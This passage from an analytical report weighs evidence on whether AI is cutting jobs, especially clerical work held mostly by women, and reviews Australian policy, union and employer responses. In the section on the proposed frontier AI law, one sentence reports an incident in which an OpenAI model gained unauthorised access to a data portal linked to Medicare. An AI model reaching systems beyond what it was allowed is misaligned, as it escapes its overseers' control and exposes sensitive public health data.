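The payroll records that DEWR hopes to use would avoid the small samples, but they would not by themselves show new graduates' occupations. Gross took occupations from the 2021 Census, when someone who graduated at 22 in 2025 was about 18 and may have been working in a café or not at all. The results for young workers therefore probably describe people who had started work by 2021 better than they describe recent graduates. To find out whether AI is keeping graduates out of their first professional jobs, researchers would need to link payroll records to each person's qualifications and current occupation.

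## Do studies of whole workforces find that AI is reducing employment?

Studies of whole workforces mostly do not find that AI is reducing employment. Researchers who have studied workers of all ages in Australia, Denmark and the United States have found no large fall in employment that they could trace to AI. The most worrying figure is an American estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, but AI is only one possible cause. Studies that compare firms have been more reassuring than studies that compare occupations, partly because they measure different things.

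### Other Australian research

In a Reserve Bank of Australia staff note dated 9 November 2026, Major found little evidence that AI had materially disrupted the country's labour market. He also saw tentative signs of weaker outcomes in occupations more exposed to AI, particularly for younger workers.

This is close to DEWR's conclusion but doesn't independently confirm it. Like DEWR, Major used JSA's automation scores and took November 2022 as his benchmark, and DEWR's report is part of the evidence he reviewed. His note describes trends but doesn't estimate how much AI contributed to them.

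A central bank needs to know why unemployment is rising because the cause affects whether lower interest rates can reduce it. Lower rates can reduce unemployment caused by households spending less. But if unemployment rises because AI has left former clerks without the skills employers want, lower rates may push up inflation before those people find work. Economists would then say that AI had raised the "non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment", roughly the lowest unemployment rate an economy can sustain without inflation speeding up.

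*AI adoption and firm demand for workers and skills*, by Mason, Chen and Evans of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compares firms instead of occupations. It uses online job advertisements from more than 4,000 firms, according to Gliddon's *CSIRO claims AI is actually creating Aussie jobs* (2026). Firms that adopted AI posted 36% more advertisements for non-AI jobs over time than firms that did not, after allowing for size, industry and location, according to CSIRO's *Research into firms adopting AI*.

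This is weaker evidence about generative AI than it sounds. HCAMag's *The 'surprising' impact of AI on Australia's labour market* reports that the study covered 2020 to 2023. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so most of the AI involved was probably of older kinds. Firms with growing sales may also be more likely to buy new technology and to hire, in which case AI did not cause the extra hiring.

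Job advertisements also don't show whether a firm is growing. A firm with 50 staff that replaces 15 who leave may post 15 advertisements without growing. Mason and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether adopters were adding workers or replacing existing ones with people who had new skills. Adopters' advertisements listed more skills over time, especially for exposed roles. That is evidence against the fear that AI makes jobs less skilled, but the longer lists of skills could make office jobs harder to get for people with few qualifications.

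### Danish workers and workplaces

The best evidence on firms comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a late 2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of their earnings, hours and occupations. The survey covered 11 occupations that are highly exposed to chatbots, including office clerks, accountants, customer support specialists, software developers and teachers.

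They then compared the earnings and hours of chatbot users and similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. The estimated effects were all close to zero, and the confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 2% by December 2024. The results were similar for daily users and for users who reported large productivity gains. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect.

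The two economists also compared workplaces and found no unusual change in employment, wage bills, hiring or departures at those that encouraged staff to use chatbots. Employment of early-career workers had declined in exposed occupations in Denmark, as in the American payroll data, but the firms that had adopted chatbots did not drive that decline. This matters for how to read DEWR's estimate because, if chatbots were directly replacing workers, employment should have fallen most where people were using them.

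Chatbots had still changed how people worked, and employers' policies made a large difference to how much people used them:

| Workplace | Workers who had used chatbots at work | Daily users |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | About 40% | About 7% |
| All three | 93% | 28% |

In workplaces with all three, 19% of workers said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

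Chatbot users were also more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, most often to IT support or clerical work. Those who switched tended to move to better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Some Danes who used AI therefore moved into better-paid work by taking clerical jobs, even though many people expected those jobs to disappear.

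Denmark is a good place to look for job losses because hiring and firing cost employers little there, so a firm that wanted fewer staff could have cut jobs quickly. But the comparison is weakened because many people used chatbots even where their employer did nothing to encourage it, so the researchers were comparing more use with less use rather than with no use. The two kinds of workplace in the table differ by about 21 daily users per 100 workers.

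The Danish data also end in December 2024, before AI agents could take on much longer tasks. They do not cover the year to February 2026, when DEWR's quarterly estimates were most consistently negative.

### The United States

#### Yale's tracking of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale University regularly checks American labour market data for signs of disruption by AI. In its 14 October 2026 edition, it found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival either.

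The lab published its first edition with the Brookings Institution in October 2025. Its researchers compared changes in the workforce since ChatGPT's release with those during the spread of personal computers and the internet, according to Workplace Insight's *Yale study finds little evidence that AI is taking people’s jobs*. They found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed largely steady, and that the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs was not rising, as NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reports.

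The American finding about unemployed people differs from DEWR's finding that unemployment in Australia has risen most among people who last worked in the most exposed occupations. The two countries' figures cover different periods and use different exposure scores, so the difference may not mean much, but it is a reason not to assume that the American results apply to Australia.

#### The missing white-collar jobs

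In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary, published a less reassuring estimate. They estimated that the United States would have had about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if employment had kept to its 2005–2019 path, but it had about 31.9 million. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

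The researchers wrote that the shortfall in workers came from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs. They named AI as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The end of the boom explains only part of the shortfall, because firms that had hired too many people would be expected to return to their earlier growth path, not fall well below it.

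The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the choice of trend. Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, had earlier estimated it at about 3 million jobs by extending the 2015–2019 growth rate of 1.9% a year. He called this an approximation in *Three Million Missing Jobs* and thought even a cautious version would leave a shortfall of 2 million. The later estimate uses a longer period that includes the 2008 financial crisis, and the two estimates also seem to cover slightly different sets of jobs.

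To see why the trend matters so much, suppose an economy had 30 million office jobs in 2019 and has 32 million seven years later:

| Assumed growth rate | Expected jobs after seven years | "Missing" jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% a year | 32.2 million | 0.2 million |
| 1.5% a year | 33.3 million | 1.3 million |
| 1.9% a year | 34.2 million | 2.2 million |

The number of actual jobs is the same in each row. Small differences in the assumed growth rate account for the whole range.

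Employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and had fallen by 1.9% by early 2026, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). This is an actual fall rather than a shortfall against a trend, but it began so early that it probably had another cause at first, though AI could have prolonged it. These industries kept increasing their output with fewer workers, which could result from successful automation or from firms trimming surplus staff after a hiring boom.

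Yale's results and the Burning Glass estimate are compatible. The main white-collar industries provide about a fifth of American jobs, and 1.5 million missing jobs would be about 1% of total employment, spread over several years. A loss that small and gradual could easily go unnoticed in the national mix of occupations. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, similarly warns that AI could be disrupting parts of the job market in ways that national data don't readily show.

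### Why studies of firms and occupations can disagree

These are the main results next to DEWR's:

| Research | What the researchers compared | Data end | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEWR | More and less exposed occupations in Australia | February 2026 | About 2% below trend (tentative) |
| Mason and colleagues | Australian firms with and without AI | 2023 | 36% more job advertisements at firms with AI |
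| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers and workplaces with more and less chatbot use | December 2024 | No average effect above 2% on earnings or hours |
| Yale Budget Lab | American employment and measures of AI use | 2026 | No clear link |
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | American white-collar jobs and their earlier trend | 2026 | 1.5 million fewer jobs |

A study of occupations counts every change in an occupation's employment, whatever the cause. If higher interest rates lead all firms to hire fewer bookkeepers, the study may wrongly attribute the decline to AI. A study of firms avoids this problem by comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't, since higher rates affect bookkeepers at both. But it can miss job losses that AI causes at firms that don't use it.

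Suppose two accounting firms each employ 100 bookkeepers. One adopts AI, needs fewer bookkeepers per client and cuts its prices, so it wins clients from the other:

| Firm | Bookkeepers before | Bookkeepers after |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts AI | 100 | 100 |
| Does not adopt AI | 100 | 80 |
| Both | 200 | 180 |

Someone comparing the two firms would conclude that AI protects jobs, because the firm that adopted it kept all its staff while its rival lost a fifth. But AI caused all of the rival's job losses, and someone studying the whole occupation would find 10% fewer bookkeepers.

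This could explain why Danish employment fell in exposed occupations without adopters driving the decline. But if adopters were taking business from their rivals, they should have grown faster, and Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference in growth. AI could still be responsible if the jobs adopters cut happened to match the jobs they added by winning new business. A cause that affected all employers, such as interest rates, is a simpler explanation for the Danish decline up to 2024.

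DEWR cannot make the same comparison for Australia, because it has no data on which employers use AI.

### Three ways to read a small effect

DEWR estimates an effect of about 2%, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Even if that estimate is right, the effect is small compared with what AI can already do. This may be because firms have adopted little AI, because AI mostly helps workers instead of replacing them, or because new work is making up for the work that AI takes over. The outlook for receptionists and accounting clerks depends on which explanation is right.

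#### Firms have adopted little AI

Job advertisements give a rough idea of how many Australian employers are using AI. In February 2026, 6.2% of Australian postings on the job site Indeed mentioned AI, up from 3.3% a year earlier, according to the site's research arm (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). *AI mentions rise in Australian job ads, Indeed says* (Williams, 2026) reports that about 8.5% of employers on the site had at least one posting that mentioned AI in early 2026, up from 5.8%, and that only 2.7% of public sector postings mentioned it.

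These figures suggest that adoption is growing fast from a low base, but they don't measure use directly. Some employers mention AI only because they use it to screen applicants, or to look modern. Many others see no reason to mention it in an advertisement, even though their staff use chatbots every day. The Danish survey shows how widespread such use can be without encouragement. Gross notes in *Kookaburras in the Coal Mine?* that Anthropic ranks Australia among the highest users of AI per person, especially for work.

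AI's effect on employment may be small so far because few Australian firms have reorganised their work around it. This is more plausible than the explanation that few people use it. An employee who drafts emails with a chatbot may save time without changing how many people the firm needs. Larger savings may come later. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Technology Investment and AI* (2025) surveyed more than 100 medium and large firms, which expected AI to save labour over the long term. If this explanation is right, the small effect so far is a poor guide to what will happen once adoption spreads.

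#### AI helps more than it replaces

In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks. An employer whose staff do this gets more done with the same number of people, so employment figures don't change.

The consultancy Deloitte argued that the limited evidence of widespread job losses in Australia could mean that AI was mostly assisting workers, and that Australians were less likely to use AI mainly for automation, People Matters reported. The limited job losses are weak evidence for this explanation, because low adoption or offsetting new work would also produce them. Deloitte also found that vacancies were already falling in some occupations that AI was disrupting, according to TechRepublic's *AI Job Losses in Australia Explained*.

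Evidence is more useful when it separates occupations more exposed to automation from those where AI is more likely to help people. Major cites SEEK research that found some signs of weaker demand in the first group and stronger demand in the second. If both effects are real, they could largely cancel out in national figures.

AI that helps workers do their jobs can also reduce the number of workers an employer needs. If ten clerks each save an hour a day, the total is more than one full-time job. Their employer may give them other work, or it may not replace the next clerk who leaves. SIEPR notes that where AI can automate many of the tasks, human resources executives see its effects mainly in combined roles and avoided hiring.

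#### New work makes up for the losses

About 17% of Danish chatbot users whose employer had a chatbot initiative reported entirely new tasks because of AI, compared with about 8% of users whose employer had none. The tasks included drafting content, checking AI's output and writing policies for its use. Some people who had never used a chatbot also had new tasks because of AI.

This is evidence of the reinstatement effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, but most of these tasks are additions to existing jobs. They may keep a current employee busy without creating a new job.

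Economists who have run government offices differ on how AI affects the need for staff. Jason Furman, who chaired the US Council of Economic Advisers when it had about 35 staff, estimated that about ten people with AI could now do much of its analytical work. Casey Mulligan, a former economist at the council, said that AI tools he had built in two federal offices had helped increase demand for economists. EconoTimes reported both views. Furman was estimating what AI could do, not setting out a staffing plan, and Mulligan was describing only two offices.

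New work may also go to people other than those who lost jobs, so total employment could stay steady while many former office workers end up in worse jobs or out of work.

### What data would tell them apart?

National employment figures can look the same under all three explanations. Firms that use AI heavily should look different:

| Explanation | What to expect at firms that use AI heavily |
|---|---|
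| Few firms have adopted AI | Clear falls in staff for exposed tasks, even if national employment hardly changes |
| AI mostly helps workers | More output per worker, with little change in hiring |
| New work offsets the losses | Fewer hires for some tasks and more for others |

Researchers would need to survey a representative sample of employers about whether they use AI, when they started, and whether they use it to help staff or to automate tasks. They would also need to link the answers to payroll records, as Humlum and Vestergaard did, and to firms' output. Payroll records that follow people between employers could also show whether the workers one firm stopped hiring found comparable jobs elsewhere.

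Australia already has the payroll records, which Gross used, so it mainly lacks data on AI adoption. Asking employers only whether they use AI would not be enough. Most Danish employers in exposed occupations already had some chatbot initiative by late 2024, and a yes-or-no answer would not distinguish a firm that bought a few chatbot subscriptions from one that had automated its accounts department.

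Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut staff by the end of 2024, which is evidence that low adoption alone was not hiding large job losses at that time. A survey of firms using the AI agents of 2026 could give a different answer, because an agent that processes invoices from start to finish leaves a clerk with less to do than a chatbot that helps her write emails does.

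## What are government, unions and employers doing about it?

The federal government has responded mainly with talks, training and monitoring. None of the training programmes it lists is specifically for young people looking for clerical work, who may be among the first to feel any effect from AI. The government is also planning a law aimed at the companies that develop the most advanced AI, but it would do little for a receptionist whose employer automates the front desk. Unions want stronger protection when employers bring in AI, while employer groups argue that existing laws are enough.

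### How ministers presented the findings

On 28 April 2026, ten weeks before DEWR published its report, Rishworth shared some early findings with a business audience at the AFR Workforce Summit in Sydney. She said that young graduates were doing well and that the mix of jobs was changing no faster than usual, but that growth was slowing slightly in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as filing clerks and keyboard operators. She added that the data described one point in time and was not a prediction.

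When the report came out in July, her main message was that AI was "not currently causing upheaval in the labour market". She acknowledged in DEWR's media release that AI "could yet reshape the jobs market". The release also suggested that the slower growth in clerical jobs might reflect longer-term changes already under way.

The release described most of the evidence fairly, but it left out DEWR's estimate that employment in clearly exposed occupations was about 2% below its earlier trend. It also said the report found "no significant impact on overall employment growth", but the report's model can't show this because it only compares occupations with one another.

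A week later, Prime Minister Albanese was more upbeat. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, he cited DEWR's report as showing that graduate employment was high and technology jobs were growing. He said some roles were changing but did not mention clerical work.

Neither mentioned women's jobs, although the government had already named women as a group at higher risk of disruption. It did so in March, in its response to a House of Representatives committee that had examined technology at work (Australian Government, 2026). The response also listed First Nations people, mature-aged workers, people with disability and people in regional areas, but not graduates or young people. This gives some official support to the headline's claim about women, though the government gave no figures for the risk.

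### What the federal government has done so far

| Step | Date | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Plan | 2 December 2025 | Current policy |
| Response to the House committee | March 2026 | Published |
| AI Employment and Workplaces Forum | First ministerial meeting on 29 April 2026 | Developing guidance for employers |
| Review of gaps in workplace law | Part of the National AI Plan | Unfinished in May 2026 |
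| AI standards law | Announced on 15 July 2026 | Bill planned for early 2027 |
| AI regulator | Announced on 10 November 2026 | Needs the new law |

The National AI Plan favours existing laws over a single new one. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, reported that the government had paused work on ten mandatory guardrails proposed by Ed Husic, a former industry minister. Ministers and regulators now deal with AI in their own areas, so its effects on jobs are mainly Rishworth's responsibility. Grattan (2026), in *AI’s opportunities and risks front and centre on Albanese government’s agenda*, reported that ministers hold a range of views, which some describe as a tug-of-war between "the enthusiasts and the cautious".

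#### The forum

The AI Employment and Workplaces Forum brings together the government, unions and employers. Its members include the secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) and the chief executives of two employer groups, the Business Council of Australia and the Australian Industry Group (Ai Group), according to AAP's *Canaries in AI coalmine still chirping, jobs data shows*. The forum chose five themes: trust, capability, transparency, safety and productivity.

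The Australian Government's directory entry, *AI Employment and Workplaces Forum*, classes the forum as an advisory body. It can advise ministers but cannot impose duties on employers, and Rishworth has said that none of its members should have a veto. In their July joint statement, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, six ministers including Rowland and Wells left AI safety at work to the forum.

Progress has been slow. In *Australian Industry Group PIR Conference*, a speech given after 21 August, Rishworth said members had agreed to develop guidance on good practice in adopting AI and that their next meeting would focus on capability. In another speech, *Future Skills Organisation AI Forum*, she said the guidance would emphasise trust. It could help employers that want to involve their staff, but others could ignore it.

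#### The review of workplace law

The legal review could matter more, because it might lead to new duties. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is examining whether work health and safety laws and the Fair Work Act, which covers matters such as dismissal, redundancy and consultation, still work as employers adopt AI. The issues include surveillance, discrimination and work intensification, according to *AI and the Digital Transformation of Workplaces*, briefing papers that DEWR released under freedom of information law.

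DEWR planned to consult unions and employers and then publish the review, but officials were still working on it in May 2026. According to the papers, the government will make the final decision on publication. In her later speech to Ai Group, Rishworth described the forum's work but did not mention the review.

The government says existing workplace laws apply to AI. In its March response, it said that employers remain accountable for decisions made with AI and that the usual redundancy rules apply. It also accepted that more analysis is needed to check whether these protections work in practice.

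#### The proposed AI law

In his July speech, Albanese announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI. They would cover the location of large data centres, their use of power and water, and artists' control over whether AI companies train on their work. He also created an Office of AI in his department to coordinate the standards.

In November, he added safety rules for companies that develop frontier AI (the most advanced models) and a regulator to enforce them. This followed a June incident in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). They would also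 have to assess risks and disclose their safety frameworks, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

The law may make AI safer, but it does not address the risk of job losses. A developer could meet all of these requirements and still sell software that replaces payroll clerks. Nothing announced so far would give the employer buying that software a new duty towards its staff.

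### The unions' case

The ACTU, the national union body, has called for legally binding protections since 2024. Its *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, published on the day of the November announcement, supports the new law but argues that workers' rights must also deal with employers that use AI "to cut jobs, intensify work, and degrade job quality".

The ACTU's main example was Qantas, which had announced the same day that it would cut and outsource 850 jobs as it stepped up its use of AI. The ACTU also cited job cuts at the banks NAB and ANZ and at the design software company Canva. These cases show that large employers are cutting jobs while adopting AI, but they don't show how many of those jobs AI replaced. At Qantas, at least some of the cuts are due to outsourcing. The proposed law would not have prevented any of these cuts, which supports the ACTU's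 point that rules for developers are not enough.

#### The Australian Services Union's survey

The Australian Services Union (ASU), whose members are mostly women, surveyed workers in the industries it covers. These are the main results:

| Survey result | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work | 73% | 78.5% |
| Expect AI to change their role significantly within three years | 39.9% | 51.3% |
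| Believe AI could make their job redundant within ten years | Not reported | 43% |
| Training in AI at work | Not reported | 32.5% |
| Consultation about AI at work | Not reported | 33.2% |

Page reported the survey in November 2026, but some of the results had already appeared in early October in *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout* (McNamara, 2026), an article on the union's submission to a parliamentary committee.

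The survey is useful evidence that many ASU members use AI without training and worry about what it will do to their jobs. It can't show how likely they are to lose those jobs, because it measures beliefs. Union members may also be more worried than other workers, and people with strong views may be more likely to respond. Page's article gives no sample size. It also doesn't compare women's answers with men's, so the results don't show that women are at greater risk.

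Page describes the 32.5% as the share of workplaces that offer training. But the union surveyed workers, so the figure is probably the share of workers who said their workplace offered it. A large employer with many union members would then count many times. If the union surveyed different people in 2025 and 2026, some of the change in the figure could come from the change in respondents.

Employers must already consult staff about significant changes at work, but giving staff a chatbot may not count as one. The 33.2% consultation figure therefore does not mean that two-thirds of employers broke the law.

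Other polling suggests that concern extends beyond the ASU. In her April speech, Rishworth cited a RedBridge poll in which 73% of workers thought AI would be bad for job security. RedBridge seems to have asked about job security in general, whereas the ASU asked people about their own jobs, so the figures are not directly comparable.

The ASU wants a "Digital Just Transition", which it sets out in a five-point plan:

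- All workers should have AI tools that reduce tedious work without increasing workloads or unfair monitoring.
- Governments and employers should fund a national programme of training in AI and digital skills, with support for people changing careers.
- Clear rules should ensure that AI helps employees rather than replacing them.
- Industrial awards, which set minimum pay and conditions, should recognise skills such as judgement and teamwork as AI takes over routine tasks.
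- Workers should receive a share of the productivity gains through shorter working weeks.

Career support and fairer job classifications would be the most relevant measures for clerical workers. But fairer classifications would help only those who keep their jobs. A shorter week would have the same limit unless employers hired more people to cover the hours.

### Employers and the opposition

Employer groups argue that new AI rules could reduce investment and productivity in Australia. The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, wants the government to apply existing laws to AI. In the council's *Productivity Commission provides the right middle ground on AI regulation*, chief executive Bran Black praised the commission, the government's economic advisory body, for recommending this.

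Black also said the European Union and Canada had missed out on investment by regulating early and were beginning to change course. HRD's *Australia urged to act now on workplace AI before rules become unworkable* reported his comments from the April summit, along with the opposite view from the John Curtin Research Centre, which called for a review of the Fair Work Act to address AI's risks.

Ai Group makes a similar economic argument. It said in 2025 that Australia's productivity growth had been falling for a decade and was close to zero since the pandemic, partly because businesses had invested too little in new technology. In *AI adoption will drive productivity*, it presented AI as a chance to reverse this and called for "sensible regulation".

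These arguments are stronger against broad rules for AI than against better protection at work. A company choosing where to build a data centre may well care about the rules for AI developers. It is much less likely to care whether an accounting firm has to talk to its bookkeepers before automating their work. Higher productivity could also create jobs elsewhere in the economy, but that would not necessarily help the bookkeepers who lost theirs.

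The opposition has not set out a detailed position on AI and jobs in its recent statements, but it proposed a parliamentary committee on AI, which the government agreed to support. In *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposition spokesmen Hastie, Duniam and Violi said the committee would examine whether existing laws were adequate and how AI would affect productivity and living standards. In *Dissenting report*, from an earlier Senate inquiry, McGrath and Reynolds, two senators from the same side of politics, argued that AI policy should protect national security and intellectual property without getting in the way of AI's opportunities.

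According to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), Parliament set up the new committee on 20 August 2026, with a final report due by 30 November. The committee's 13 areas of inquiry are broad enough to include jobs and skills. A separate House inquiry is examining whether the National Employment Standards, the minimum conditions in the Fair Work Act, still suit the way people work.

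### Which measures would reach the workers at issue?

The evidence so far is most concerning for clerical workers, who are mostly women, and for young people trying to start in office jobs. The two groups need different kinds of help, which might mean helping an experienced payroll clerk move to a new occupation or a school leaver find a first employer.

#### Retraining clerical staff

The government lists many training programmes in its March response. The largest by number of places offers one million free scholarships for a short online course in adopting AI responsibly. Others fund digital skills in vocational education or help people prepare for work. An app called Career Pathfinder suggests ways to move out of occupations in low demand.

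The response describes these programmes but gives no results, such as how many displaced workers found comparable jobs after training. A job-finding rate alone would not show that a programme worked, because some workers would have found jobs without it. If 60 of every 100 retrained clerks found work within a year, but 55 of every 100 similar clerks did so without the course, retraining would have helped about five in every 100. The government would also need to compare the two groups' pay and hours, since a few shifts a week do not replace a full-time job.

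In London School of Economics research cited by Rishworth, 93% of workers whose employer had provided AI training used AI at work, compared with just over half of the others. Those with training saved 11 hours a week, compared with 5 hours for those without. Employers that offer training may differ in other ways, so the training may not explain the whole gap. More importantly, the research covers people who still had jobs, so it doesn't show whether retraining helps a displaced clerk. An employer whose staff save 11 hours a week may also decide that it needs fewer of them.

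A short AI course could help a clerk keep up with changes in her job. If the job disappears, she is more likely to need a qualification for a growing occupation, time to complete it and enough money to live on while she studies. This matters most for workers with low adaptive capacity, such as older clerks with few savings in places with few employers.

Rishworth also wants employers to move affected staff into other roles, for example from call centre operator to quality checker. That could work for some, but a call centre that automates most of its calls is unlikely to need as many checkers as it had operators.

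Another option is to move women into trades, which AI threatens less. The government gave Ai Group $6 million over three years to support women in construction and manufacturing, and Rishworth has suggested that data centre developers set targets for employing women. These programmes might suit some younger women, but many clerks close to retirement are unlikely to move into physical work.

#### Consulting workers

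Consultation is the most direct protection existing clerical staff have, because it happens before they lose their jobs. If an employer explains its plans early, workers can propose other ways to use the technology, ask for training or start looking for another job.

The government cites research by JSA and the OECD suggesting that AI projects work better when employers involve their staff. This is a good argument for consultation, but it is about whether the technology succeeds rather than how many people keep their jobs, and a well-run consultation can still end in redundancies.

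Employers must also consult before dismissing 15 or more people for economic, technological or similar reasons, and notify the government. The government uses these notifications to watch for job losses linked to AI, but many relevant losses will not appear in them. If 20 medical practices each replaced one receptionist with AI, 20 jobs would disappear and no practice would have to notify the government. An employer that stopped replacing staff who left would not have to notify it either, because it would not have dismissed anyone.

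A duty on employers to tell staff about planned automation, however many jobs it affects, would cover more clerical workers. The government could apply the duty only to larger employers to limit the cost to small businesses. The duty would still not help people who have yet to be hired, because they have no employer to consult them.

#### Supporting entry-level hiring

The government's response is weakest for young people without degrees who want to start in clerical jobs, such as receptionist or accounts clerk. Its $47 million Next Generation Graduates programme trains people for work such as programming in AI and other technology industries, and its Key Apprenticeship Program supports construction and clean energy. Neither is designed for these young people, even though Australian payroll records show that hiring is weakest in clerical jobs.

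The government could pay part of the wages of junior office staff if their employers train them. This would lower the cost of hiring beginners, whether AI or remote work is making them less attractive. But some employers would collect the subsidy for people they would have hired anyway, and others might choose a subsidised school leaver over an older clerk. Training people for tasks that AI will soon take over would also have little point. A small trial that combined office work with a broader qualification would make more sense than a national scheme.

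#### Monitoring by sex, age and region

Better monitoring would show who needs help, though it would not help anyone directly. DEWR's monitoring does not currently match the government's own list of groups at higher risk. The list includes women, mature-aged workers and people in regional areas, but DEWR does not report separate outcomes for any of them. It does so only for young people, who are not on the list.

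The payroll records that DEWR hopes to use could fill much of this gap. The department could use them to compare women with men in the same exposed occupations, and older clerks with younger ones. It would need to track hiring and hours as well as total employment.

Results by region would show where displaced workers have the fewest alternatives. If three employers in a country town stopped hiring clerks, national figures would barely change, but a clerk who lost her job there might have nowhere else to apply.
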